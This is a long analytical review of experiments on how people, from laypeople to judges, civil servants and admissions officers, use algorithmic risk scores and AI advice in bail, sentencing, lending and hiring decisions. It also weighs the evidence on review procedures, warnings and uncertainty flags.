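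Professionals who used the generic AI rated it about as fair as those who used the other version rated theirs, although the researchers had explained the difference. Those who said they had relied on the AI did not follow it noticeably more than those who said they had not. A manager may therefore learn little about how reviewers use a tool by asking whether they trust it or whether it treats people fairly.

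Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest one reason why a warning might not be enough. The interviewees generally saw themselves as representing their employer's view and were not inclined to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. In the experiment, the professionals were told that the AI might discriminate, but not what to do about it. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent the other 1,398 participants.

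### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers can produce unequal results without favouring either group in general if they find advice more believable when it matches what they already think about a group. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) calls this selective adherence and tests it in three experiments.

Selective adherence can lead to unequal treatment even when an algorithm makes the same number of mistakes about each group. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for ten teachers from an ethnic minority and ten from the majority. If a school head accepts eight of the predictions about minority teachers and four of those about majority teachers, twice as many minority teachers as majority teachers suffer from the algorithm's mistakes.

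In the first experiment, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign of automation bias.

The second experiment, with 904 people, repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. This time participants were more inclined to follow advice that fitted a stereotype, such as a prediction that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority would do badly. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. The problem therefore seems to lie in how people use advice in general, and replacing the algorithm with a human expert would not solve it.

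The third experiment used the same design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence based on stereotypes. None of the three experiments found automation bias, and only one of the two that tested for selective adherence found it.

The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. The scandal may have made them unusually careful about this kind of mistake. Civil servants may also be less prone to it at any time, or the second experiment's result may have been partly due to chance. The third experiment was larger than the second, so a small sample does not obviously explain why it failed to find the effect. To learn whether the scandal mattered, someone would have to repeat the third experiment with officials who had not just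 lived through one.

### Judges and poorer defendants

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, recruited 340 real judges with sentencing experience. Each judge read a case about a man convicted of a drug offence and sentenced him to probation, jail or prison.

The researchers wrote four versions of the case and randomly assigned judges to them. In two versions, the defendant was relatively poor, a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school. In the other two, he was a computer technician with a degree. One version for each defendant included a risk assessment, and the assessed risk was the same for both. The versions were otherwise identical.

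Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, which reprints passages from the study, gives the probability that a judge would send the man to jail or prison.

| | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Judges were more lenient toward the poorer man without the assessment and toward the richer man with it. The same information raised the poorer man's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points and lowered the richer man's by about as much.

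The average for the two men hardly changed, from 52.7% without the assessment to 52.8% with it. A researcher who looked only at how many people the judges locked up would have concluded that the assessment had no effect.

Skeem and her colleagues explain the reversal by noting that a sentencing judge considers both how much blame the defendant deserves and how likely he is to offend again. In a survey they cite, eight in ten judges thought both should count. Poverty may make a crime seem more excusable but also make another crime seem more likely. On their account, a judge who reads a risk assessment starts to think about risk, so the poverty that had counted in a defendant's favour now counts against him.

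This differs from overriding a prediction, because the judges never gave their own estimate of the risk. The experiment therefore can't show whether they thought the score was too low for the poorer man, or accepted it for both men and cared about it more in one case. The researchers suspect that stereotypes led judges to read the same score as a much higher risk of rearrest when the defendant was poor. If so, some judges may have counted the same facts twice, because some risk tools already include education and similar measures of disadvantage.

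The size of the effect is uncertain. If the 340 judges were divided equally, about 85 saw each version, and the standard error of the gap between two versions is roughly 8 percentage points. The 13.7-point gap in the poorer man's favour, without the assessment, could therefore be chance. The reversal, a swing of 30.5 points with a standard error of about 11, is harder to attribute to chance. But the researchers had not predicted it. They had tentatively expected class to matter equally with and without the assessment, so their explanation came after they had seen the data.

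The researchers also chose a case that would make an effect easy to find. The offence could reasonably lead to either probation or incarceration, and the defendant's risk was in the middle to upper range. Class might matter less if the judge had less discretion or the defendant's risk was plainly low. The researchers think the effect would probably be weaker for real judges, who also see fuller files and meet the people involved. They warn that the result may not extend to other offences.

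### Why the studies differ

Results were mixed among both professionals and laypeople. The judges responded differently to rich and poor defendants, and the German bankers and recruiters favoured Germans whether or not they had a fair AI. The civil servants showed no selective adherence. Among online workers estimating risk, the 2018 study found racial differences in how people used the score, but the later Pennsylvania study did not.

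Awareness of discrimination is a more promising explanation, but the Joint Research Centre study makes it doubtful too. Its participants knew which AI might lead them to discriminate, and they followed it as often as the fair one. Awareness could still have made the civil servants more careful, because a national scandal involving their own profession is a much stronger reminder than a sentence in an online experiment. A warning about bias placed next to a score is unlikely to help much on its own.

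The tasks also differed in how they allowed people to treat groups unequally. A participant who estimates risk can do so only by getting the risk wrong for one of the groups. A sentencing judge can agree that two people are equally risky and still punish them differently, and an employer can knowingly give up some money to hire the person he prefers. Equal treatment in a prediction task is therefore weak evidence that the same people would treat groups equally when making decisions.

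Results about one kind of group also can't be assumed to hold for another. In the Joint Research Centre study, the same professionals, looking at the same applicants, started out favouring women and Germans. Only the gender bias changed after they used the fair AI, so a legislator who saw only the gender results would have thought that a fair AI solved the problem.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the decisions people make with an AI, as well as the AI itself. To check whether reviewers treat people with the same score differently, a court needs only the scores, the decisions and each person's group. It does not need to know what the people it detained would have done if released. In the invented example, this comparison would show that the reviewer detained a quarter of the people in group A's 30% band and nobody in group B's. It would not show why, so the court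 would still have to ask for her reasons. She might have had relevant information about those ten people that the tool lacked.

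## How a score changes what people decide, beyond what they predict

Two judges can agree about a defendant's risk and still disagree about whether to jail him. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, set out the arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the defendant misses court or commits a crime if released, V the harm if that happens, and J the harm of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble. Releasing him has an expected cost of p × V, and detaining him has an expected cost of (1 − p) × J. The two costs are equal when

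p = J / (J + V)

A judge who wants to minimize expected harm detains anyone whose risk is above a threshold, which depends on how bad she thinks needless jailing is compared with a mistaken release. If she thinks they are equally bad, her threshold is 50%. If she thinks needless jailing is three times as bad, it is 75%, and she releases a man with a 60% risk whom a judge with the 50% threshold would jail. A risk score can improve her estimate of the risk, but it doesn't measure how bad either harm is.

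Public lending involves a similar choice. The US government offers home improvement loans to people on low incomes who can't get affordable credit from a bank, so the programme would have no purpose if it refused everyone a bank would refuse. An official has to weigh the chance of default against the applicant's need. Two applicants may both have a 30% risk of default, but refusing the one with a leaking roof does more harm.

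If seeing a risk score makes people care more about risk, as well as changing their estimate of it, then installing a tool changes the policy, even if nobody intended that. Defenders of risk tools usually assume that a score changes only the estimate. Kelly Roberts Freeman of the National Center for State Courts, quoted in GovTech's *Risk Assessment Algorithms Can Unfairly Impact Court Decisions*, describes the tools as giving judges information without telling them what to do with it.

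### Separating the estimate from the decision

Earlier experiments could not test whether a score changes people's decisions other than by changing their predictions. Green and Chen cite a study in which 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence, and a low-risk one a shorter sentence, when they saw a risk assessment. The students may have given risk more weight, or they may only have changed their minds about how risky each defendant was. Both explanations are also possible for the 340 judges in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*.

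In May 2020, Green and Chen ran an experiment to tell these explanations apart. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the responses of the 2,140 who finished and passed the checks. They had randomly assigned 1,040 of these people to a pretrial setting and 1,100 to a government loan setting.

The pretrial cases came from the same federal records as the 2018 study, and the score used the same five facts. For the loans, Green and Chen trained a similar model on 45,218 home improvement loans from LendingClub. The model used the applicant's income, credit score and home ownership, and the loan's size, interest rate, monthly payment and length. Its AUC was 0.69, about the same as the pretrial model's. Participants saw cases drawn from 300 defendants or 300 borrowers. The tutorial explained the competing aims, and the score appeared as a percentage with no recommendation.

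Half the participants in each setting saw the score and half did not. Within each half, about three-quarters decided whether to release a defendant or whether to approve a loan in each of 30 cases. The rest estimated the risk in 40 cases. Everyone received $3, and those estimating risk could earn up to $1 more for accuracy.

Green and Chen asked some participants to estimate risk and others to make decisions, because asking a person for an estimate makes her think about risk, which is the effect they wanted to measure. They then used the first group's estimates as a substitute for the second group's. If a participant who had seen the score decided on a defendant, her "perceived risk" was the average estimate for that defendant among participants who had also seen the score. Each average came from about 18 people.

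Green and Chen then fitted a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a decision (the natural logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't):

log-odds of detention or refusal = a + b × risk + s × (c + d × risk)

Risk is measured in units of 10 percentage points, and s is 1 for people who saw the score and 0 for everyone else. The model also accounts for how strict or lenient each participant is, differences between cases, and the order in which people saw the cases. If the score affects only people's estimates of risk, c and d should both be zero.

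| | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| a: starting level | −2.74 | −4.15 |
| b: effect of 10 points of risk | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| c: change when the score is shown | −1.14 | +0.74 |
| d: extra effect of 10 points when the score is shown | +0.27 | +0.05 |

All of these are statistically significant except the last loan figure. In the pretrial setting, the score made decisions more sensitive to risk. Each additional 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. In the loan setting, sensitivity hardly changed, but the odds of refusal at any given level of risk were about twice as high with the score.

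### Two people who see the same risk

Suppose two participants both believe that a loan applicant has a 30% chance of default, but only one has seen the score. For the participant who hasn't seen it, the log-odds of refusing the loan are −4.15 + 3 × 0.60 = −2.35, a probability of 8.7%. For the participant who has, they are −4.15 + 0.74 + 3 × 0.65 = −1.46, a probability of 18.8%.

The published figures for other levels of risk show how the two settings differ.

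| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Refused loan, no score | Refused loan, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

The score helped defendants who seemed safe and hurt those who seemed dangerous. It hurt loan applicants at every level.

Participants did not seem to notice the change. Afterwards, those who had made decisions divided 100 points among the aims that an official should consider. People in the loan setting gave the likelihood of repayment 41 points if they had not seen the score and 39 if they had, but the difference was not significant. In both settings, people who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

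### Better estimates, same number of loans

As in the earlier experiments, people who saw a score estimated risk more accurately. The improvement was especially large for loans, where the average estimate fell from 38.5% to 24.3%, closer to the 15.3% of sampled borrowers who had defaulted. Although people judged applicants to be safer, they did not approve more of them. The refusal rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a change small enough to be chance.

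Green and Chen used simulations to estimate what would have happened if the score had improved the estimates and changed nothing else. They fitted models of how participants estimated and decided, then applied them to 4,231 other loans. A decision is accurate here if it refuses a borrower who defaulted or approves one who repaid.

| | No score | Better estimates only | Better estimates and changed weighing |
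|---|---|---|---|
| Loans refused | 22.2% | 14.9% | 23.2% |
| Accurate decisions | 70.8% | 75.6% | 70.7% |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 11.5% | 18.1% |

If the score had only improved participants' estimates, they would have approved more loans and made fewer mistakes. But it also changed how they weighed risk, which cancelled both gains. Their decisions were no better than before at meeting the programme's aims of helping people on low incomes and limiting defaults.

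The study's headline result, that the score reduced government aid by 8.3%, also comes from this comparison. The figure is the difference in percentage points between the simulated refusal rates of 14.9% and 23.2%. Compared with having no score, the simulated reduction in aid was only one percentage point.

In the pretrial simulation, which used 4,375 other defendants, giving more weight to perceived risk widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. This 1.9-point increase appears in the study's summary as a 1.9% increase in racial disparity. The gap grew because Black defendants had higher perceived risk on average.

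Yet the same change reduced detention for both groups, by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 for white ones. It also raised accuracy from 57.7% to 60.4% and reduced false positives. Better estimates alone would have had none of these effects, so in the pretrial setting the extra weight on risk produced the benefits as well as the wider gap.

The actual decisions changed in the same direction, although the size of the effect on the racial gap is unclear. Detention fell from 44.5% to 42.1% when participants saw the score. Green and Chen report that the racial gap rose from 8.8 to 10.4 points, but the detention rates they give for each race imply a smaller rise, from 9.0 to 9.6. The simulations can't establish the size of the effect either, because their very small p-values come from running the same fitted model 1,000 times, which leaves out most of the uncertainty about the participants.

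### Did people really care more about risk?

The method is valid only if the people who made decisions perceived the same risks as the people who made estimates. In both settings, there are reasons to doubt that they did.

In the pretrial setting, participants' risk estimates varied widely around the average. Seeing the same score may have made them agree more about each defendant's risk. Their decisions would then have followed the average estimate more closely, and the regression would have shown greater sensitivity to risk even if nobody cared more about it. Green and Chen consider a related explanation, that the score made people more confident, and respond that participants did not report more confidence. But people can agree more without feeling more confident, so this response does not rule out greater agreement as an explanation.

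In the loan setting, people may be bad at expressing their sense of an applicant's risk as a number. A participant who thinks an applicant is "probably fine" might write 40% without a score and 25% with one, and approve the loan either way. The score would have corrected the number without changing the participant's sense of the risk, but the regression results would wrongly suggest greater caution.

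Green and Chen reject the similar idea that the score influenced estimates more than decisions. Among applicants whose estimated risk fell, only 52% became less likely to be refused, and the researchers find it implausible that the score lowered risk estimates among people making predictions while raising them among people making decisions. But chance would also produce a roughly even split if the people making decisions had barely changed their view of the applicants.

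How people use percentages could explain some of the apparent doubling in the odds of refusal, but it can't explain all of it. Refusals fell more for applicants whose estimated risk fell more, and the share of accurate decisions dropped from 72.2% to 70.5%, so the score did affect decisions.

Research on numbers in general makes it more believable that a score really changes people's priorities. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, report 21 experiments with over 23,000 people. In one, participants chose between a cheap hotel and a better-rated, more expensive one. When the rating was a number and the price was a row of symbols, 51.6% chose the better-rated hotel, compared with 33.0% when the price was the number. A follow-up with restaurants found that people did not consider an attribute more important when it appeared as a number, which resembles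 the unchanged priorities in Green and Chen's survey. A risk score similarly expresses risk as a number and leaves liberty or need in words. However, none of these experiments used risk scores, and the loan profiles already gave income as a number.

### Distortion or correction?

Green and Chen regard the extra weight on risk as a change in public policy that nobody debated or approved. This objection is strongest if the balance participants struck without a score was the right one. But no legislature had chosen that balance either, so a departure from it could be an improvement.

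Based on the regression, a typical participant was equally likely to detain or release someone at an estimated risk of about 46% without the score and 45% with it. By the formula at the start of this section, the score barely changed how participants weighed needless jailing against harm after release. They applied their threshold more consistently when they saw the score.

This looks more like a correction than a distortion, at least if risk is the legal basis for the decision. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the legal aim as setting the lowest bail that will secure court appearance and public safety. A court with that aim should rarely detain someone with a 10% risk, and participants did so less than half as often with the score as without it.

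The wider racial gap complicates this defence. Freeman told GovTech that people in heavily policed neighbourhoods are more likely to be arrested, so a high risk of arrest is not the same as a high risk of committing a crime. If the score partly measures policing, giving it more weight makes decisions more consistent by an unfair standard.

For loans, the balance point fell from about 69% to just over 52%. Participants went from acting as if refusing a good borrower were more than twice as bad as lending to a defaulter to acting as if the two mistakes were about equally bad. The figures are rough because few applicants had perceived risks that high. If the change is real, it alters the purpose of the programme. Whether it is a distortion depends on how many defaults the government will accept to reach people in need, which the experiment did not specify.

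Lawmakers might want the extra weight on risk. Faddoul and colleagues argue that requiring a risk tool already expresses a preference for statistics over a judge's professional experience. But a legislature that wanted stricter lending could say so openly. If lawmakers wanted only better estimates, they would also get a change in how decisions weigh risk, which they had not asked for.

Building the policy's values into the score, for example by lowering it for applicants in need, might not help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites Cowgill and Stevenson's argument that officials who disagree with those values might ignore the score altogether. The score would also no longer reflect risk alone.

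### What laypeople can show

The participants had no legal duties, never met a defendant and spent about 19 minutes on the whole task. Those who made decisions were paid the same amount whatever they chose. GovTech nevertheless presented the study as evidence that algorithms may lead judges to change their priorities.

The experiment shows that a score can change decisions in ways that the change in risk estimates doesn't explain, so anyone who claims that a tool merely informs its users needs evidence from those users. The experiment can't show how large the effect would be among officials, or even its direction. The same kind of participants responded differently to defendants and loan applicants, and Green and Chen don't know why.

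Statutes and precedents specify what judges should weigh, which might help them resist the effect. But Green and Chen cite research in which judges and financial professionals were as susceptible as laypeople to how a choice is framed.

Officials also face pressures that were absent from the experiment. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge suffers an extra loss if she releases someone against the tool's advice and he then commits a crime. If needless jailing and harm after release are equally bad, and the extra loss is as large as either, her threshold for detention falls from 50% to 33% whenever the tool recommends detention. If she put a man's risk at 40%, the recommendation would lead her to jail him instead of releasing him, without changing her estimate.

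Studies of real courts offer some evidence of such pressure. Albright found that bail judges in Kentucky became more lenient when the state added lenient recommendations to the risk predictions the judges already had. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, judges seeking re-election are much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants.

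## Whether a different procedure makes review better

In most of the experiments so far, people saw the score beside a file and used it as they liked. A better procedure might have helped them. For example, a court could explain the score, warn judges about its limits, or have them write down their own estimate before they see the score.

In March 2019, Green and Chen compared several procedures in a larger follow-up to their 2018 study. They recruited 1,156 people on Mechanical Turk to judge defendants and 732 to judge loan applicants. Each person estimated the risk in 40 cases from a pool of 300, in steps of 10%. The defendants came from the same federal records as in 2018, and the loans came from LendingClub. The risk scores had AUCs of 0.66 for defendants and 0.71 for loans. Participants received $2 and could earn up to $2 more through the Brier reward, which pays most for honest and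 accurate percentages.

### One score, five procedures

Software randomly assigned the participants in each setting to one of six conditions.

| Condition | What participants did |
|---|---|
| No score | Read the profile and estimated the risk |
| Plain score | Saw the score as a percentage next to the profile |
| Pre-filled answer | Found the score already selected on the answer form, but could change it |
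| Predict first | Answered from the profile alone, then saw the score and answered again |
| Explanation | Saw the score and a list of the facts that had notably raised or lowered it |
| Outcome feedback | Saw the score, answered, and then learned what the person had actually done |

The pre-filled answer imitates courts that treat a tool's output as the default. Green and Chen hoped the explanation would stop people from counting prior convictions twice, which participants in the 2018 study seemed to do. The feedback was a simple form of training.

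To compare the conditions, they calculated a "gain" for each one:

gain = (reward in this condition − reward with no score) / (reward of the score alone − reward with no score)

The gain is 0 if people shown a score do no better than those without one, and 1 if they do as well as the score alone. For loans, people averaged 0.757 without a score and 0.802 with the plain score, while the score alone averaged 0.823. The gain from the plain score was therefore (0.802 − 0.757) / (0.823 − 0.757), or 0.68.

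| | Pretrial reward | Pretrial gain | Loan reward | Loan gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
| Outcome feedback | 0.751 | 0.011 | 0.779 | 0.327 |
| Plain score | 0.774 | 0.464 | 0.802 | 0.682 |
| Predict first | 0.782 | 0.603 | 0.813 | 0.821 |
| Score alone | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

(The rewards in the table are rounded, so gains calculated from them differ slightly.) The pre-filled answer and the explanation made no significant difference compared with the plain score.

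No procedure achieved a gain above 1, which would mean that reviewers had improved on the score. Reviewers did better in the conditions where they more often entered exactly the score. This relationship was clear for defendants (p = 0.012) and borderline for loans (p = 0.055). The better procedures may therefore have worked largely by getting reviewers to agree with the score, even though their job is to check it.

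Someone who entered 30% for every case without reading it would have averaged about 0.78 for defendants, 32.3% of whom committed a violation, and 0.81 for loans, 26.0% of which ended in default. People who saw the plain score did slightly worse than this constant answer in both settings. People who predicted first matched it for defendants and beat it slightly for loans. The best and worst procedures were about 0.03 apart in each setting, a larger gap than the roughly 0.02 by which the score alone beat the constant answer.

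The evidence that feedback did harm is strong (p < 0.0001 in both settings). The advantage of predicting first over the plain score is less certain, with p-values of 0.041 for defendants and 0.019 for loans. Green and Chen compared four procedures with the plain score in each setting, and neither p-value is below the 0.0125 that a standard correction for four comparisons would require. The published effect sizes also suggest that their tests treated one person's 40 predictions as independent, which makes p-values too small. However, predicting first performed best in both settings, which supports the result.

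### Why feedback hurt

In the pretrial setting, outcome feedback eliminated nearly all the benefit of having a score. Participants began entering the exact score less often right after the first case. On the first defendant, before any feedback, 42.9% of participants in this condition did so, compared with an average of 26.4% over the next 39 defendants. Predictions of 0% became 1.8 times as common for defendants and 2.8 times as common for loans.

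Green and Chen attribute this to the form of the feedback. A defendant either commits a violation or doesn't, so the feedback never showed that "40%" had been a good answer. Many participants seem to have concluded that they should guess the outcome, and moved their answers toward 0% or 100%.

The Brier reward drops sharply when a participant predicts 0% or 100% for an uncertain outcome. If a defendant's real risk is 40%, a prediction of 40% earns 0.76 on average, a prediction of 0% earns 0.60, and a prediction of 100% earns 0.40. A participant who switches to predicting only 0% or 100% can therefore lose money even if she sorts defendants just as well as before.

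This may be why feedback looked better in other experiments. Lin and colleagues found that it made people's unaided predictions more accurate, but they counted every estimate above 50% as a yes, so moving an estimate from 70% to 100% did not change its measured accuracy. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who collected yes-or-no answers, did not report this kind of damage either.

The harm may therefore be specific to people who estimate percentages and see one outcome at a time. None of these experiments tested feedback on groups of past estimates. For example, a court could tell a judge that 14 of the last 50 people she rated at about 30% missed court. That would show her whether her estimates were too high or too low, without suggesting that each one should have been 0% or 100%.

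### Why predicting first helped

Participants who predicted first gave two answers for each case, so Green and Chen could check where the improvement came from.

| | No-score group | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 0.750 | 0.772 | 0.782 |
| Loans | 0.757 | 0.799 | 0.813 |

Participants' first answers, given before they saw the score for that case, were already much better than those of the no-score group, although both groups could see only the profile at that point. These first answers accounted for about 70% of the total improvement for defendants and 75% for loans.

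Participants who answered before seeing the score must have learned from the scores on earlier cases. Their first answers about defendants got better over the 40 cases, and their first answers about loans improved sharply after just one. Since one case is too few to learn which facts about a borrower matter, they may mainly have learned that the score tends to be lower than their own guess, and lowered their estimates. People with the plain score could have learned this too, but they had no earlier answer of their own to compare it with.

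A judge who has already seen a thousand scores has probably learned all she can from them about the general level of risk. If so, she would not get most of the benefit that laypeople got from predicting first. That would leave the second step, from first to final answer, which added 0.010 for defendants and 0.014 for loans.

The Pennsylvania study found that the order made practically no difference to accuracy. Its participants had less to learn from the tool, since they already knew the base rate and had practised on cases with outcomes. Accuracy was also measured from yes-or-no answers, which miss most changes in a percentage estimate. As *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* points out, experiments on recidivism differ in the kind of prediction they ask for, how they pay participants and who can take part, so two of them can get different results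 without either being wrong.

### Relying on the score when it is good

An ideal reviewer would follow the score only where it is accurate. Green and Chen tested whether reviewers did this by checking whether the score influenced their predictions more when it earned a higher reward.

The test covered five procedures in each of two settings, loans and defendants. People relied more on the score when it did better in only one of the ten cases, the explanation condition for loans (p = 0.006). In three others, all with defendants, they relied on it less when it did better, and one of these was also the explanation condition. The other six showed no relationship. This is weak support for explanations, because the one good result out of ten came from a procedure that had the opposite result in the other setting.

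The test is also harsh, because whether a score of 30% earns a high reward in a particular case depends mostly on luck, which no reviewer can foresee. Even calibrated scores earn different rewards on average, from 0.91 for a score of 10% to 0.75 for a score of 50%. Reviewers who trusted middling scores more than low ones would therefore appear to trust the score at the wrong times.

Participants in the feedback condition had less excuse than the 2018 participants for misjudging the score's accuracy, because they learned every outcome. Their ratings still had no significant relationship to how the score had performed. Under the most accurate procedure, predicting first, people in both settings tended to rate the score higher when it had done worse on their cases. Green and Chen do not explain this. More confident participants did not make significantly better predictions under any procedure.

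The explanations were unlikely to expose an error, because the profile already contained every fact the model used. A participant who read that a defendant's prior arrests had raised his score could see the arrests in the profile but had no other source to check them against. Seeing the main factors behind a recommendation did help the loan evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement*, but they were professionals handling real applications. An explanation is probably more useful to someone who can spot a mistake in it, as an Allegheny County screener might if the tool listed "no earlier referrals" for a family she knew had several.

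### The racial gap

The pretrial participants again responded differently to Black and white defendants. When the plain score was higher than the unaided prediction, its influence averaged 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. Such scores had more influence on predictions about Black defendants under every procedure, but the difference was not statistically significant for pre-filled answers or explanations. In a final survey, 4.4% of participants said they had considered race and 2.2% said they had deliberately ignored it.

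Predicting first reduced the gap in influence from 0.38 to 0.07, or by 81.5%, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because Green and Chen measured influence from different starting points. They used each person's own first answer for people who predicted first, and the average answer of the no-score group for everyone else. Measuring from a participant's first answer can't detect whether that answer was already too high for Black defendants.

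A second measure avoids the problem by comparing participants' final answers with the score under every procedure. With the plain score, participants' departures from it raised the predicted risk of Black defendants relative to white ones by an average of 2.3 percentage points. Having participants make their own prediction before seeing the score cut this gap to 0.6 points, which was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Outcome feedback increased the gap from 2.3 to 4.1 points.

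Predicting first seems to have made treatment more equal, but perhaps only because people ended up closer to the score, which left less room for unequal departures from it. If so, the procedure would not correct unfairness in the score itself.

The explanations did not remove the racial gap they were meant to address. Participants who could see which facts the score had already taken into account still departed from it upward for Black defendants and downward for white ones (p < 0.000001). They may have counted those facts twice anyway, or the gap may have had another cause.

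### A warning on every score

A warning is easier to introduce than a new procedure, and at least one court has required warnings. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing only if five written warnings accompanied the report. One warning is that the company that makes COMPAS keeps the calculation secret, and another is that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high risk.

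Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. The participants were 878 American laypeople who had served on juries or had similar experience. The researchers used 50 real cases and knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated the chance of reoffending, rated their confidence and decided whether to grant bail.

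The warnings changed people's estimates and their confidence but not their bail decisions. They also didn't make people better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried to make the warnings more effective by rewriting them in plain language, telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were, and using more cases of violent crime, but the results were essentially the same. The warnings also had no effect on bail decisions when participants saw the prediction from the start, without first deciding on their own.

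A participant's estimate can change without changing their decision if it stays on the same side of their threshold. Green and Chen's 2020 experiment had the reverse problem, where decisions changed in ways the estimates couldn't explain.

Participants followed the advice less when Engel and Grgić-Hlača combined strong graphic warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. But they mainly departed from it when it was closer to the truth, so the strongest version of the warning did harm.

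A general warning is the same for every defendant, so it can lower a reviewer's trust in the tool as a whole, but it doesn't help her identify which scores deserve less trust. If the tool predicts better than she does, trusting every score less will usually make her predictions worse.

Even laypeople with jury experience may know less than judges about what the warnings refer to. Judges would also see the same five warnings in case after case, and people tend to stop reading text that never changes.

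### Flagging the uncertain scores

A warning could instead appear only on uncertain predictions. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of handling these predictions. Under "selective friction", the reviewer sees every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. Under "selective abstention", the software hides the uncertain predictions, and the reviewer decides those cases without a prediction. They work through both approaches for consumer credit and for the risk of reoffending.

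They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the model's estimate of the chance of the outcome. H is 0 when p is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. Whoever sets up the system chooses a threshold, and the system flags or hides any prediction with a higher H.

In the invented court with 100 defendants, the formula gives an entropy of 0.61 for a risk of 15%, 0.88 for 30% and 0.97 for 60%. With a threshold of 0.9, the yellow flag would appear on exactly the 20 people in the top band. Pretrial scores rarely go much above 60%, so for such tools "uncertain" would mean much the same as "high risk". A judge who can see the 60% score would learn nothing new from the flag. It would be more useful to a reviewer who sees only a label such as "high risk", and the models that Sargeant and colleagues imagine give only labels.

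High entropy also doesn't mean that the score is wrong. A tool may put someone at 50% because it has too little data on people like him, or because people like him really do miss court half the time. Entropy is the same in both cases, but the reviewer might be able to help only in the first, and only if she has information about the man that the tool lacks.

Sargeant and colleagues' main conclusion is that friction is easier to defend than abstention under British equality law. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are scarce in a model's data, so abstention would send more people from those groups into a slower and less consistent process. It also discards a prediction that might still have helped. Friction avoids both problems because everyone goes through the same process.

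Friction can also put one group at a disadvantage. Suppose a bank's model recommends 100 applicants from each of two groups, and flags 30 recommendations in the group with little credit history and 10 in the other. A loan officer who turns down a fifth of the flagged applicants will refuse six people from the first group and two from the second, even though she treats all flagged files alike. A prejudiced officer could do more damage, since she could cite the flag as a respectable reason to refuse someone the model had recommended. Sargeant and colleagues consider this the most troubling case.

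The paper reports no experiment, and its two models, loan officer and judge are all hypothetical. Its evidence comes from other studies, including findings that uncertain predictions cluster in under-represented groups, and research by Angelova and colleagues in which most overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. According to the paper, it is not yet known whether friction improves decisions. It recommends studying whether flags lead to different override rates for different groups.

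There are some data on other ways of slowing reviewers down. Having people make their own prediction first helped a little in the 2019 experiment, but in the experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, extra effort made people less likely to correct wrong suggestions. It probably matters when the extra effort is required. Effort before the reviewer sees the score gives her an opinion to compare with it, while extra work to disagree with the score discourages her from doing so.

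When to show advice can also depend on the reviewer. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) built a system that offers advice only when it is likely to help the user decide. In a large experiment, people made significantly better decisions with this system than with advice on every case. This is more promising than withholding advice whenever the model's prediction is uncertain, because a reviewer may most need advice on a case that is hard for her but that the model can predict with confidence.

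### Admissions officers and an arbitrary score

The 2026 admissions experiment also bears on uncertainty. Lee and colleagues showed officers a score from one of two similarly accurate models and tested whether arbitrary differences between the scores swayed them. The researchers did not tell the officers how sure either model was.

The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants, typically by about two steps on a ten-step scale. Seeing the more favourable score raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could easily be zero. The effect didn't grow steadily with the gap between the two scores, as it should have if officers were following the score they saw.

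Lee and colleagues can rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. Because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, a one-point increase would still raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

The way the university used the score may explain why it had so little effect. The university gave officers a rough rank from 1 to 10 as a guide to where to focus, and didn't use a cutoff to admit or reject anyone. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters. A court could copy this arrangement, but the experiment can't show whether it would work, because every officer used the same procedure. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers ignored the score or took it seriously while allowing for small differences.

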